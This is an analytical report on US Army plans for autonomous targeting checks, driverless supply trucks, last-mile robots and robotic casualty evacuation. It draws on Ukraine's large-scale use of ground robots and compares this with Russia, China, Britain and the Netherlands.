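Israel has had a munition of this kind since the early 1990s. Its Harpy drone detects, attacks and destroys enemy radar transmitters, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It is the strongest of the three best-known cases because the drone is designed to select radars. The task is narrow, since the drone can find a radar by its transmissions but could not find a tank under trees that way. Nor can it determine from the signal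 who is standing beside the radar.

The evidence on Russia's V2U is weaker. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator, even when radio control is impossible. But this account of its capabilities comes from Russia's opponent in the war, and it does not establish how often the V2U has chosen a target alone or how often it chose wrongly.

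The third case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible autonomous use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to the operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had selected their own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out precision strikes from start to finish. The missing data link does not settle the question, because an operator could have chosen the target before the link dropped. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators chose the targets for drones that could adjust their flight after losing the signal. The Libya case is therefore weak evidence that a machine has selected and attacked people on its own, but it doesn't rule out that this has happened.

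The same hardware can operate under different rules. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to engage. The Army's fires package includes loitering munitions, so the Army will have to make a similar choice about how much of their capability to use.

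### How long should the check take?

Speed protects gunners. American officers have concluded from Ukraine that forces have to move within seven or eight minutes or come under fire. Speed can protect bystanders too, because targets move. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in a minute, and a shell aimed at its old position may hit someone else. Dan Driscoll, then the Army secretary, argued in July that the greater danger to national defence was moving too slowly. Software also saves labour. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps, using a targeting system called Maven, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

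Very little of the time savings requires anyone to rush the approval. In the published trials, the clearest savings came from connecting guns sooner and not retyping data. If software cuts three minutes from a seven-minute mission, the Army could add 30 seconds to the approval check and still fire two and a half minutes earlier.

But extra time helps little if the approver sees only what the software has selected. An article in War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap", in which the software presents a single "best" target and filters out the alternatives before the commander sees them. Supporters of faster targeting can reply that showing everything would bring back the overload the software is supposed to relieve. Ellis similarly said in November that people who monitor many things get tired.

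The right human check probably depends on the target. An enemy gun that is already firing has given away its position and may leave within minutes. With a parked truck in a village, there is usually time for a second drone to look from another angle, and a mistake would do more harm. The approver could see the strongest alternative explanation for each object they review, without reviewing all 1,000 objects.

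The Army could test how well such a check works by placing decoys, tractors and friendly vehicles on the range without telling the approvers, then counting how many approved missions against them reach the gun. It would need to repeat the test with rested and tired crews, and with different time limits, to learn how much safety each extra second adds.

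## How would robots move supplies and wounded soldiers?

Artillery that fires more often runs out of shells sooner, and the trucks that resupply it must cross ground under enemy drone surveillance. Col. Ken Bernier, who manages the Army's purchases of robots and payloads, divides resupply into three stages, Inside Unmanned Systems reports. A heavy truck brings a pallet forward, a medium-sized vehicle distributes the supplies to scattered units, and a small vehicle takes ammunition, spare parts and medical supplies to troops at the front. The Army runs a separate programme for each stage but planned them together, hoping to find common solutions.

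| Programme | Journey | Companies | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Transport Vehicle System | Pallets to a brigade's supply area | Carnegie Robotics | Prototypes reach a unit by mid-fiscal 2027 |
| Project Sustainment | From the supply area to dispersed forward units | AM General, American Rheinmetall, Carnegie Robotics, HDT Robotics, Stratom | Unit trial, January to March 2027 |
| Infantry Last Tactical Mile | To troops at the front, and back with casualties | American Rheinmetall, Forterra, HDT Robotics, Hendrick's Motorsports, Maren-Go, Overland AI | Assessment with a unit, early 2027 |

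### The heavy truck

The Army's Palletized Load System truck can pick up and set down its own load without a crane or forklift, according to Army Recognition. The Autonomous Transport Vehicle System is a kit of hardware and software that lets such a truck drive without a crew. Army slides published by NDIA (2024), a defence industry association, show that the kit goes on trucks with electronic controls and that the Army wants to reach full autonomy in increments.

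The Army began looking for driverless supply trucks because of roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, Breaking Defense reports. In 2017 it set up a project called Expedient Leader Follower, which closed by 2023 without giving units a working capability, according to FW MAG. The project's successor is expected to raise the output of a division's truck company by 50 per cent, the same outlet reports.

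The successor is also late. In February 2025 Janes reported that the Army planned to field it within 12 to 18 months, funding permitting. That period ended in August 2026, and a unit will not have even prototypes until about spring 2027. The Army has nevertheless announced that it intends to sign a ten-year production contract with a single company (U.S. Army's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026)). The contract would let the Army order as many or as few trucks as it likes, so it could avoid buying a fleet if the trial went badly, but it would depend on one supplier for a long time.

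### How a convoy drives itself

According to the production notice, the truck can move in formation with other vehicles, follow waypoints planned in advance, or be driven remotely by a soldier.

When robotic trucks move in formation, soldiers usually drive the front vehicle and the trucks behind copy its path. The U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* describes the goal as three soldiers in an armoured lead vehicle, followed by nine loaded trucks with nobody aboard. If each of those trucks would otherwise carry a driver and a commander, the convoy exposes three people instead of 21, though those three are still in the vehicle most likely to hit a mine first.

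In a typical design, the lead vehicle transmits its path as a series of points, and each truck steers through them while its sensors keep a set distance from the truck in front. This works well off-road because the soldiers in the lead vehicle have already judged whether the ground will hold, but eight heavy trucks have churned up that ground by the time the last one crosses it. The spacing is a compromise. Driving closer together makes the trucks an easier target, but they can lose each other in dust if the gaps are too long.

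A truck following waypoints has no such guide, so it has to work out a path between the points from what its cameras and laser scanners detect, and decide whether a dark patch is a puddle or a ditch. Commercial self-driving cars avoid much of this difficulty by using mapped roads, but people have to map them first, and an army can't send people to map a route the enemy is shelling. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a trial at Fort Benning, Georgia, in which human drivers spent the first weeks recording approved routes so that the companies could build their maps.

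Satellite navigation may also fail, because it is easy to jam. The truck can then estimate its position from wheel rotations and motion sensors, but the errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance travelled (an invented figure), the truck is 200 metres off after 20 kilometres, which could put it on the wrong side of a stream. Matching the view to landmarks on a stored map corrects some of the error. Navigation is easier for a truck in formation because it mainly has to track the vehicle ahead.

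If a tree has fallen across the track, the truck can stop, go round or signal for help. Going round takes it off the ground that the lead vehicle has shown to be free of mines. The safest default is probably to stop and let a soldier take over by remote control, but this requires a working data link at that spot and leaves the rest of the convoy waiting in the open.

Civilians are a harder problem for driverless trucks than trees are. A truck that always stops for people protects bystanders, but it also lets the enemy halt the convoy by sending somebody to stand in front of it. A crew can shout, get out and talk, or judge that a frightened family is only trying to cross. Without a crew, either soldiers in the lead vehicle have to walk back or a remote operator has to judge the scene through a camera. Before using these trucks on public roads, the Army needs to decide who may order a stopped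 truck to move again, and on what evidence.

In autumn 2021 the Army completed more than 3,000 miles of robotic driving at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, with two versions of its software and three types of vehicle (Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*). That total doesn't show how fast the vehicles went or how often a soldier had to take over. The frequency of takeovers matters because each truck in a convoy adds more of them. If each truck needed help once every ten miles, a convoy of nine would need it 45 times on a 50-mile journey, which is far too often for a crew of three that is also driving and watching for an ambush.

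Off-road conditions vary too much for one desert trial to show how well supply robots will work elsewhere. Snow, for example, can hide both the track and the ditch beside it. The Army next plans to test supply robots in the cold at Camp Ripley, Minnesota, according to *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026).

### From the pallet to the platoon

After the truck sets down its pallet, someone has to sort the load, because one pallet may hold supplies for several units that are kilometres apart and keep moving. Project Sustainment covers that work. Its vehicles will deliver close to the line of fire but not right up to it, according to *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT* (Molinelli, 2026). If only the driving were automated, soldiers would still have to load and unload the boxes, so the Army chose Stratom partly for its experience with robotic cargo handling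 (Stratom, 2026).

Forward units also need electricity for radios and drone batteries. Stratom's team promises a vehicle that generates and distributes power, and HDT Robotics, now trading as BLADE, offers a six-wheeled hybrid that can supply power from its batteries, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BLADE unveils Dire WOLF logistics UGV for the Army's 'Project Sustainment'*. American Rheinmetall will build four hybrid vehicles that take spoken orders, Truck News' *American Rheinmetall taps Harbinger platform for Army autonomous logistics vehicles* reports.

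Several of the five entries involve the same companies. Forterra supplies the driving software for both American Rheinmetall and Stratom, and Carnegie Robotics is both a contender and a partner of BLADE. Forterra and Carnegie Robotics are also the two companies that competed to automate the heavy truck, and Forterra is in the last-mile programme too. Shared software makes it easier to control the whole supply chain from one screen, but a fault in that software could stop vehicles at more than one stage.

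The Army calls the final stretch to the troops the "last tactical mile". In April 2026 it asked companies for a robot that could supply a rifle platoon or a company headquarters, drive on and off roads without satellite navigation, and give off few detectable signals, including on the final approach (Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Seeks Unmanned Ground Vehicle for “Last Tactical Mile”*). It did not set a payload or a range (DefenseScoop's *Army wants unmanned ground vehicle for ‘last tactical mile’*, 2026). These demands conflict because a bigger robot needs fewer trips but is easier to see and hear, and a robot that stops transmitting to avoid detection can't report that it is stuck.

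On 11 August the Army announced that it had chosen six companies, whose proposals range from commercial equipment to purpose-built robots (John, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*, 2026). Each will deliver four prototypes, so soldiers could have 24 vehicles to compare. Overland AI is offering ULTRA, a Polaris off-road buggy that runs Overland's software, and American Rheinmetall is offering a version of the Mission Master robot it already sells to the Marines (Breaking Defense, *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*, 2026). Mobility Engineering's *U.S. Army Tests Innovative Autonomous Tactical Vehicle Prototype* (2025) reports that the Army had already assessed ULTRA for delivering supplies at an exercise in the country of Georgia in July 2025.

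Price could decide whether any of these robots is useful in a long war. *Let's Make Innovative Ideas*, an article on the U.S. Army's website, argues that the Army's existing ground robots are too expensive for work in which many will be lost. In a hypothetical example, a $200,000 robot that survives ten deliveries on average adds $20,000 to the cost of each delivery, while a $30,000 robot that survives the same number adds $3,000. If the cheaper robot survived only two deliveries, it would add $15,000 to each, still less than the expensive one.

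### Boats instead of bridges

Supply routes in the Pacific often start with a sea crossing, and the Army is short of vessels. It had about 70 watercraft in 2024, down from 134 in 2018, and fewer than 40 per cent were fit for use, according to Military Times' *US Army wants up to 100 drone boats to fill watercraft gap* (2026). The Army's sustainment command in Hawaii wants 30 to 100 autonomous boats that each carry eight to ten standard shipping containers, and hopes to test one in summer 2027. It would keep the boats in ports from Korea to Australia and control them from Hawaii. *How The U.S. Army's 'Navy' Aims To Go More Autonomous* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Army also wants to add autonomy to its existing crewed vessels.

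The trials so far have used much smaller loads. In 2025 operators in Rhode Island steered a boat carrying a loaded ground robot towards a port in Hawaii, more than 5,000 miles away (U.S. Army's *Redefining logistics*). A robot that can drive itself off the boat solves the unloading problem, at least for small cargoes. Ten shipping containers would need a ramp or a crane, and probably people on the dock. During the RIMPAC naval exercise in 2026, an uncrewed vessel delivered newly made spare parts to a Navy ship and then drone components to the 25th Infantry Division, according to the U.S. Navy. In the Philippines that June, soldiers used autonomous boats to scout ahead of a crewed supply ship for its last six miles into port, but the boats carried no supplies themselves (Military Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise*, 2026).

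A $5.9 million contract combines the sea and land stages. Neya Systems and its partners plan to send fuel more than 100 nautical miles in uncrewed boats, then divide it among several ground robots, with one operator overseeing everything (Seapower Magazine's *Neya Systems Wins $6M Large-Scale Autonomous Fuel Distribution Contract* (2026)). The enemy can't stop the delivery by destroying one vehicle, because the fuel is split between them. But all of it still passes through one transfer station on the shore, which would be the obvious place to attack.

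### A wounded soldier on a robot

The last-mile robots must also carry at least two casualties from where they were hurt to a collection point, "without causing additional harm to the patient". The robot replaces the soldiers who carry a stretcher over this first and most exposed stretch, and an ambulance or helicopter still takes the casualties on to a surgeon.

A robot can carry a wounded soldier, which frees as many as four people per casualty, and it can enter places where a commander would not send a medic. It can't tighten a tourniquet that has slipped, clear a blocked airway or notice that the casualty has stopped responding. A medic watching by camera could spot some of these problems but couldn't fix them. Jolting during the ride can also worsen a fracture or restart bleeding.

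Gibbs sees the robot as a fallback for when a helicopter cannot get in. The US Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment, based in Europe, expects this to happen often in a war like Ukraine's, where short-range air defences threaten helicopters and drones target medical teams, according to Dnes.bg's *Роботи на бойното поле*, a Bulgarian report of a Business Insider article. The regiment tried the UNEX, an amphibious electric robot from Ukraine that can carry 1,700 kilograms, in evacuation drills in Lithuania in spring 2026 (El Español's *EEUU cambia el rescate en combate* (2026)). Drills can test how quickly soldiers load a stretcher and how rough the ride is, but not how an untreated patient would fare.

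An officer quoted in the Bulgarian report wants these robots to be as cheap as possible because many would probably not survive combat. That standard makes sense for carrying water and ammunition but is a poor one for a vehicle carrying two people. A design that the Army expects to lose often may be the wrong one for casualties, even if soldiers can convert it in minutes.

Moving a casualty by robot will still sometimes be the right choice. Suppose a soldier is bleeding internally and no crewed vehicle can come until dark, four hours away. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The soldier has a 40 per cent chance of dying during the wait. A robot can leave now, with a 10 per cent chance that the enemy destroys it and kills the casualty. If it gets through, the soldier still has a 10 per cent chance of dying on the way for lack of care. The total risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19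 per cent, so the soldier should go by robot. A soldier with a broken leg who faces a 1 per cent risk by waiting should wait.

The choice is harder when a crewed ambulance is ready to leave at once. Suppose it has the same 10 per cent chance of a fatal hit, but the medic aboard halves the casualty's risk of dying from the wound on the way to 5 per cent. The casualty's total risk of death falls to 14.5 per cent, so the ambulance is safer for the casualty. But a hit would also kill the driver, the commander and the medic. On average, there would be about 0.45 deaths per ambulance journey and 0.19 per robot journey. Sending the robot would therefore save lives overall, but it would increase the casualty's risk to spare the crew.

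A commander who wants to minimize deaths will send a robot to collect a wounded soldier, but a medic, whose duty is to the patient, has reason to object. The commander also has two reasons to hesitate. If the robot breaks down halfway, rescuers may have to go out anyway, to a worse place than the one where the soldier was hit. Soldiers also take risks partly because they trust that someone will come for them, and a rule of always sending a robot could weaken that trust.

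The Army's notice specifies the vehicle but not who decides whether a casualty travels alone. The medic knows how long the patient can last, the unit's commander knows what the enemy is doing along the route, and the robot's operator knows whether the link to it is working. A sensible rule would let the commander give the order and the medic veto it on medical grounds, and would give a conscious casualty a say. If no medic can reach the casualty, the soldiers who are there will have to decide, so the Army should train them to do so.

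### Is supply the easy case?

A supply robot can get people killed, even though supply looks like the least controversial job for a robot. The machine carries no weapon and never has to decide who is an enemy, and a lost load of water is easy to replace. Ukraine already relies heavily on ground robots for this work.

A supply robot can lead the enemy to the soldiers it is supplying. A drone that spots the robot on a track can find a hidden platoon by following it, and this is easier if the robot takes the same efficient route each night. The Army demands low emissions on the final approach to reduce this risk, but the robot still leaves tyre tracks.

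The enemy can also capture a stranded robot, along with its cargo, its radio and a record of where it was going. Any casualties aboard would become prisoners. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Army is looking for an autonomous vehicle that can recover disabled equipment when the network is down. Until it has one, a commander must choose between abandoning the robot and sending soldiers into the danger it was supposed to spare them. Automatically erasing the stored route after the robot has been stuck for some time would help keep it from the enemy, but friendly troops might need that data to find the robot.

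The biggest vehicles endanger bystanders most because a loaded heavy truck needs a long distance to stop. The US directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to unarmed trucks, however dangerous they are, so other safety rules have to protect people on the road.

A supply robot may later be armed. The Hunter Wolf, a cargo robot that can haul 2,800 pounds, can also carry machine guns, according to *US Army seeks ‘last mile’ robot for medevac and resupply* (Peck, 2026). At Fort Polk in April 2026, soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division used one version to move cargo and another armed with a remotely operated .50-calibre machine gun. BLADE derived its Project Sustainment vehicle from a combat robot. In AM General's design for an earlier supply programme, which the Army has since folded into Project Sustainment, one partner was responsible for a "weapons payload", NextGen Defense reports.

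The open interfaces that let soldiers swap a cargo bed for stretchers should also make it easier to add a gun. The enemy would then have reason to treat every similar robot as armed, including those carrying the wounded, even if only a soldier could fire the gun. Using the same robot to take ammunition forward and bring casualties back also makes it harder to claim the legal protection given to medical transport. The Army could reserve some robots for casualties, but it would then have fewer to carry supplies.

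## What have Ukraine and other armies done with these machines?

Ukrainian soldiers already use robots under fire for much of the supply and rescue work that the US Army plans to do with them. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The American trials used a few ground robots at a time.

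### Who runs Ukraine's robots

Ukraine has a separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and also gives robots to its ordinary brigades. It created the branch in June 2024 to put aerial, naval and ground drones under one command, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). A drone battalion's chief of staff told a conference in Lviv that the branch's doctrine covers strikes, mine-laying, supply, engineering and evacuation (*Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo*, Defense News, 2026).

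Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has its own ground-robot company or battalion, so its commander can order a supply run without borrowing machines from another headquarters. The number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026. Some formations have gone further, such as the National Guard's Khartiia corps, whose Lava regiment combines scout drones, attack drones and ground robots and has its own laboratories.

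Ukrainian units log each successful mission in Delta, the software Ukraine uses to follow the battle, and earn "e-points" that they can spend on robots, drones or jammers in an online military marketplace. This sends equipment to units that use it. It may also favour units on easier ground, where more robots complete their missions, over those that need replacements most.

The ministry also buys robots centrally. Defense News reported in May that the ministry had contracted 25,000 for the first half of the year, but in July the ministry put the total since January at just over 22,000, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). The earlier number was probably a plan. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make the machines.

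Units are still short of these machines. Andrii Kopach, who commands Lava's ground robots under the call sign "Mathematician", said his soldiers were turning machine-gun robots into supply carriers, so they were giving up some fire support missions (NV (2026)). Another commander said such a conversion takes about two hours.

### What the mission figures count

| Period in 2026 | Missions reported |
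|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| March | More than 9,000 |
| May | More than 14,000 |
| August | 25,143 |
| October | 31,398 |
| 1 January to early June | More than 50,000 |
| 1 January to late July | 66,300 |

The figures for May and early June come from *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026), and the August figure comes from UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). UA.News attributes its totals to the National Guard alone, but this is probably a mistake, because its January figure is the same as the ministry's figure for the whole military.

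The monthly counts rise steeply, but the running totals don't quite match them. Between early June and late July the total grew by only about 16,000, or some 8,000 to 10,000 a month, compared with 14,000 in May and 25,000 in August. Either missions fell sharply in early summer or the July total was out of date when the ministry released it. Bidochko's figure of more than 100,000 missions by 20 August is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's numbers, which imply about 82,000 if the figure covers only 2026. Robot use has clearly grown several times over, but the exact totals are less reliable.

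None of these reports mentions an audit by anyone outside the Ukrainian state. A mission must be verified before it earns e-points, which should discourage units from inventing missions, but they still have good reason to log everything they can. Because units log successes, the totals don't show how many robots set out and never arrived.

The ministry's totals combine supply and evacuation. The best breakdown comes from a single unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade, where about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation, 2 per cent are combat and about 3 per cent are everything else, including mines. The brigade's robots increased their monthly deliveries from 30 tons to 300 tons in the year to January 2026. At the ministry's normal load of 200 to 300 kilograms, delivering 300 tons would take 1,000 to 1,500 successful trips a month.

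Claims about evacuation by robot differ widely. The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now carry all its wounded and dead off the battlefield. UA.News, relaying soldiers from Lava, reports that robots carry out no more than 0.3 per cent of all medical evacuations. That total may also include every later transfer by ambulance, but UA.News doesn't explain the figure. Military intelligence's Artan unit reported rescuing 45 soldiers and delivering 41 tonnes over the summer of 2026, but didn't say how many robots or journeys this took (London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets*).

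Defense News also writes that the General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 per cent. Bidochko traces the number to a 2024 General Staff model, which forecast how far systematic use could reduce casualties in the units that robots support. Nobody seems to have published a measured result.

Mine-clearing, the US Army's first priority, is the least documented use of these robots. Khartiia used mine-laying and mine-clearing robots in an operation in December 2024. *Ministry of Defence has authorised deployment of 50 ground robots* (2026) reports that the ministry approved a new sapper robot, the NEO-1, in 2026. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) lists mine-clearing among the jobs for which Ukraine has used robots extensively. None of these accounts gives the number of lanes opened or the share of mines missed. American planners can therefore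 learn a good deal from Ukraine about supply, but much less about breaching a defended minefield.

### How long a robot lasts

Kopach says a supply robot survives three or four missions near Kupiansk, in the Kharkiv region, but may survive 15 to 20 elsewhere. The chief executive of Tencore, a robot manufacturer, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. According to the news agency UNIAN, a platoon commander told the Associated Press that the cost of the machines is felt when the enemy destroys three or four in a week. These figures come from individual commanders and a company that sells replacements, and there is no national loss rate to check them against.

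The mission totals allow a rough check. If robots lasted 15 to 20 missions on average, October's missions would have used up about 1,600 to 2,100 of them. At the Kupiansk rate of three or four missions each, they would have used up 7,800 to 10,500, while Ukraine was contracting for only about 3,000 a month. Ukraine could not have sustained that for long, so robots at Kupiansk probably last far fewer missions than average.

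The robots cost between about $1,000 and $64,000 each. Ukrainian units bought 1,028 of them through one of the military's online marketplaces for 487 million hryvnias, or roughly $11,000 each. Spread over the missions it survives, a robot at that price costs about $3,000 per mission near Kupiansk and $600 or $700 where it lasts 15 to 20 missions.

Commanders will sacrifice several robots to save one person. One soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The enemy destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him out after a journey of 64 kilometres. Six rescue teams on the same route might have lost a dozen people or more. But the platoon commander admitted that some wounded soldiers decline to travel by robot, probably because so many robots are destroyed.

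### Who is driving?

A person nearly always drives Ukraine's ground robots. Rowland and Hester, retired soldiers who argue that a brigade needs large numbers of robots, note that most of them are remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, according to Military Times. The chief executive of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, estimates that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. RAND notes that because people still drive them, robots don't greatly reduce the number of soldiers an army needs, though the operator survives when the robot is hit.

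In autumn 2026 the Lava regiment reported what it called the first autonomous supply mission in combat. Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* reports that a robot covered 93 per cent of a 20-kilometre route by itself and an operator drove it the other 1.4 kilometres. UA.News and UNIAN reported that it travelled almost 20 kilometres with no human intervention, which is wrong by the regiment's own account.

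Before the supply robot sets out, another robot travels the route and scans it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to build a three-dimensional model. The supply robot then follows the model, using its cameras to detect the road, its edges and any obstacles. The operator can correct the track or set a speed for part of it, but no longer has to steer constantly. Kopach wants one "dispatcher" to supervise several robots this way.

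This was self-driving rather than mission autonomy, on a single trip reported by the unit that made it. Kopach told the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal that he expected robots to drive parts of a route within six to 18 months, but thought it would take at least three to five years before a robot could complete a whole task alone.

### What breaks the link

Distance is the first difficulty. Manufacturers designed many early robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now cross 15 to 20 kilometres of ground that drones can reach. A robot's antenna is also close to the ground, so a low ridge can block a signal that a flying drone would receive. Typical radio range is about seven kilometres, and a small aircraft carrying a transmitter can extend it to 30 kilometres, according to CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*.

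Starlink satellite terminals remove the range limit, but trees block the signal, heavy jamming can cut it off, and the uplink often can't carry continuous video from a combat robot. One navigator told CEPA that a 1.7-kilometre casualty evacuation took two and a half hours because the connection dropped every five metres. "If they ran 100 missions like that, 95 would fail," he said. Since mid-2026 Russia has also fielded jammers that flood the frequencies Starlink uses. Russia aims them at drones flying deep behind the front, but they also disconnect supply robots on the same network.

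Radio jamming can't disrupt a fibre-optic link, because the signal never travels through the air. But the robot has to unreel the cable behind it, and wheels or shell fragments can cut it. Units therefore keep several kinds of link and switch between them as the ground and the jamming change. The Kyiv School of Economics Institute wants the switching to be automatic, since an operator switching by hand may already have lost the video feed.

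Lava's software is a step towards robots that can continue or turn back without a connection. Most robots that lose their connection still sit in a crater or on an open road until someone restores it.

Terrain alone can stop a robot. In the Kharkiv region, a robot carrying a wounded soldier sank into mud in an open field, and the 58th Brigade sent a smaller robot to pull it out (UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier*). The evacuation took more than six hours.

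### A raid in Kupiansk

In February 2026 Lava used robots against a building in Kupiansk where ten Russian soldiers had dug in. Kopach, who led the mission, told 24 Kanal that the position was well protected and would have been difficult and expensive to destroy with artillery and flying drones. Khartiia's command asked whether ground robots could do it.

Planning took several days. Kopach's team chose three main machines: a heavy drone with thermobaric rockets, which kill by heat and blast, and two one-way attack robots of 200 and 250 kilograms. The drone fired at the buildings. One robot drove into the house, and the other headed for the entrance to the shelter.

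The operators sat more than 40 kilometres away, but a mobile fire team had to move temporarily to within 15 or 20 kilometres. Enemy drones caused problems on the way. Kopach says that without help from the weather, the robots would almost certainly not have arrived in full strength, if at all. Ordinary supply robots couldn't reach the area.

*Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces*, published by Militarnyi, reports the corps's claim that the attack killed all ten soldiers and that none of its own fighters were on the battlefield. The corps's press service released a video, but the report includes no outside confirmation of the deaths. Although the operation was called "fully robotized", Kopach says its aim was to clear the way for a group of infantry, who then went in on foot. He prefers to describe robots as supporting infantry rather than replacing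 them.

Other Ukrainian units describe similar limits. Officers of NC13, a robot strike unit in the Third Army Corps, told Reuters that their machines can't clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can (*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*). The corps says one machine-gun robot held a position for 45 days, but it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*). NC13 says that in summer 2025 it made the first capture of an enemy position and prisoners without infantry, but *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports that this is hard to corroborate.

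A supply run is more typical. *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026) describes one that a reporter watched near Kupiansk. Soldiers loaded several robots by hand at midnight, hurrying because enemy drones were circling five kilometres away. A pilot 40 kilometres away drove the first robot, nicknamed "Dream", while a second crew flew a scout drone ahead of it. Halfway there, the pilot stopped the robot because an attack drone had appeared. About an hour later the robot was hit and its cargo burned. The other deliveries got through. Nobody died, but the soldiers were within easy reach of the drones while they did the loading, which none of the machines could have done for them.

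### Russia

Ryan writes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that Russia has also formed a drone organisation at the level of a military service. Russia had a head start with ground robots because it tested its Uran-6 and Uran-9 in Syria in the mid-2010s, and it drew on that experience for the Kuryer, a robot it now uses in Ukraine (The Insider). Researchers have documented at least 32 Russian models and confirmed combat use of at least 20. Bidochko still judges that Russia carries out far fewer missions than Ukraine.

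Ukraine's claims suggest that Russia has a large fleet of ground robots. In November 2026 Ukraine said it had hit more than 4,000 of them that year, and that the losses were forcing Russia to use soldiers and armour for supply runs again. Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 was only 3,213. The two counts must measure different things, and "hit" may include robots that Russia repaired. Russia must still have sent thousands of robots forward, and it seems to use them largely for supply, though most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, its enemy in the war.

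### China, Britain and the Netherlands

China reorganised its armed forces in April 2024 and created new arms for space, cyber and information, but none for drones. It displayed ground robots for reconnaissance, clearing mines and supporting infantry squads at its military parade in September 2025. The parade showed that the vehicles exist, but not how many units have them or how well they cope with jamming.

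Britain has set out a plan to spread uncrewed machines through its existing army. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended a mix of 20 per cent crewed vehicles, 40 per cent reusable drones and robots, and 40 per cent expendable weapons such as shells and one-way attack drones. It also proposed a centre for uncrewed systems to support all the armed services. These proposals were for a future force, and the review did not base them on a robot unit already in the field.

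The Dutch army started on a much smaller scale, with an experimental robotics unit inside an ordinary brigade. In 2022 it took four armed THeMIS robots, built by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics, to Lithuania to test them with troops there. Estonia had already used the same model to carry supplies in Mali.

### What would carry over to another war?

Ukraine's robots work on a front that moves slowly. Operators drive the same routes night after night, know where the mud is, and have workshops and spare parts a short drive away. Bidochko thinks robots do best on this kind of repeatable mission. An army fighting far from home would have to transport and protect the mechanics, spares, relays and recovery vehicles its robots need.

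Speed is another obstacle. Ukrainian robots typically travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour, and often much slower. One evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 took 12 hours to cover about 12 kilometres each way. Such speeds are tolerable when the front is static, but the robots would fall behind an advancing armoured brigade. The Army's self-driving trucks should do better on roads.

The basic case for using robots probably does apply to other armies. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, is almost certain that they will find many uses for robots even if NATO never fights quite as Ukraine does. Small states on NATO's eastern border have the most to gain, since they share Ukraine's shortage of soldiers and would be defending ground they know. Bidochko also recommends copying Ukraine's shared software, common standards and operator schools, none of which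 depends on trench warfare.

A 2025 article in Red Diamond, a US Army publication, drew practical lessons from Khartiia's 2024 robot assault. The robots needed more maintenance and their crews more training than expected, and planners had to study jamming and terrain before choosing a route. Engineers could apply these lessons when breaching a minefield, but they could not easily use Lava's driving method because a robot would first have to cross the minefield to scan it.

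## Can one commander direct a formation of machines?

An army that gives every robot a full-time operator keeps soldiers out of danger but doesn't free any of them for other work. In 2024 Col. Scott Shaw, who ran an office at Fort Moore, Georgia, that develops infantry and armour equipment, said some robots needed two soldiers each, according to a U.S. Army article. The Army wanted one soldier to control many robots.

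An experimental infantry platoon at the same base used nine of its 18 soldiers to run three armed robots and two robot dogs. Each armed robot had one soldier to operate it and another to fire its gun, each dog had one soldier, and a sergeant led the section. Young and Winstead (2025), in *Human-Machine Integration*, describe 18 soldiers as the smallest workable number for the platoon.

The Army has been trying to improve this ratio for years. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army seeks to find mission command concepts* reports that an earlier programme, Command of Robotic Systems, aimed to make robots "helpers instead of a ball and chain".

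### From operator to commander

Military Times reports that Rowland and Hester expect the change to come in four stages. Soldiers would first operate individual systems, then supervise several at once, then coordinate mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and eventually command autonomous formations through mission command.

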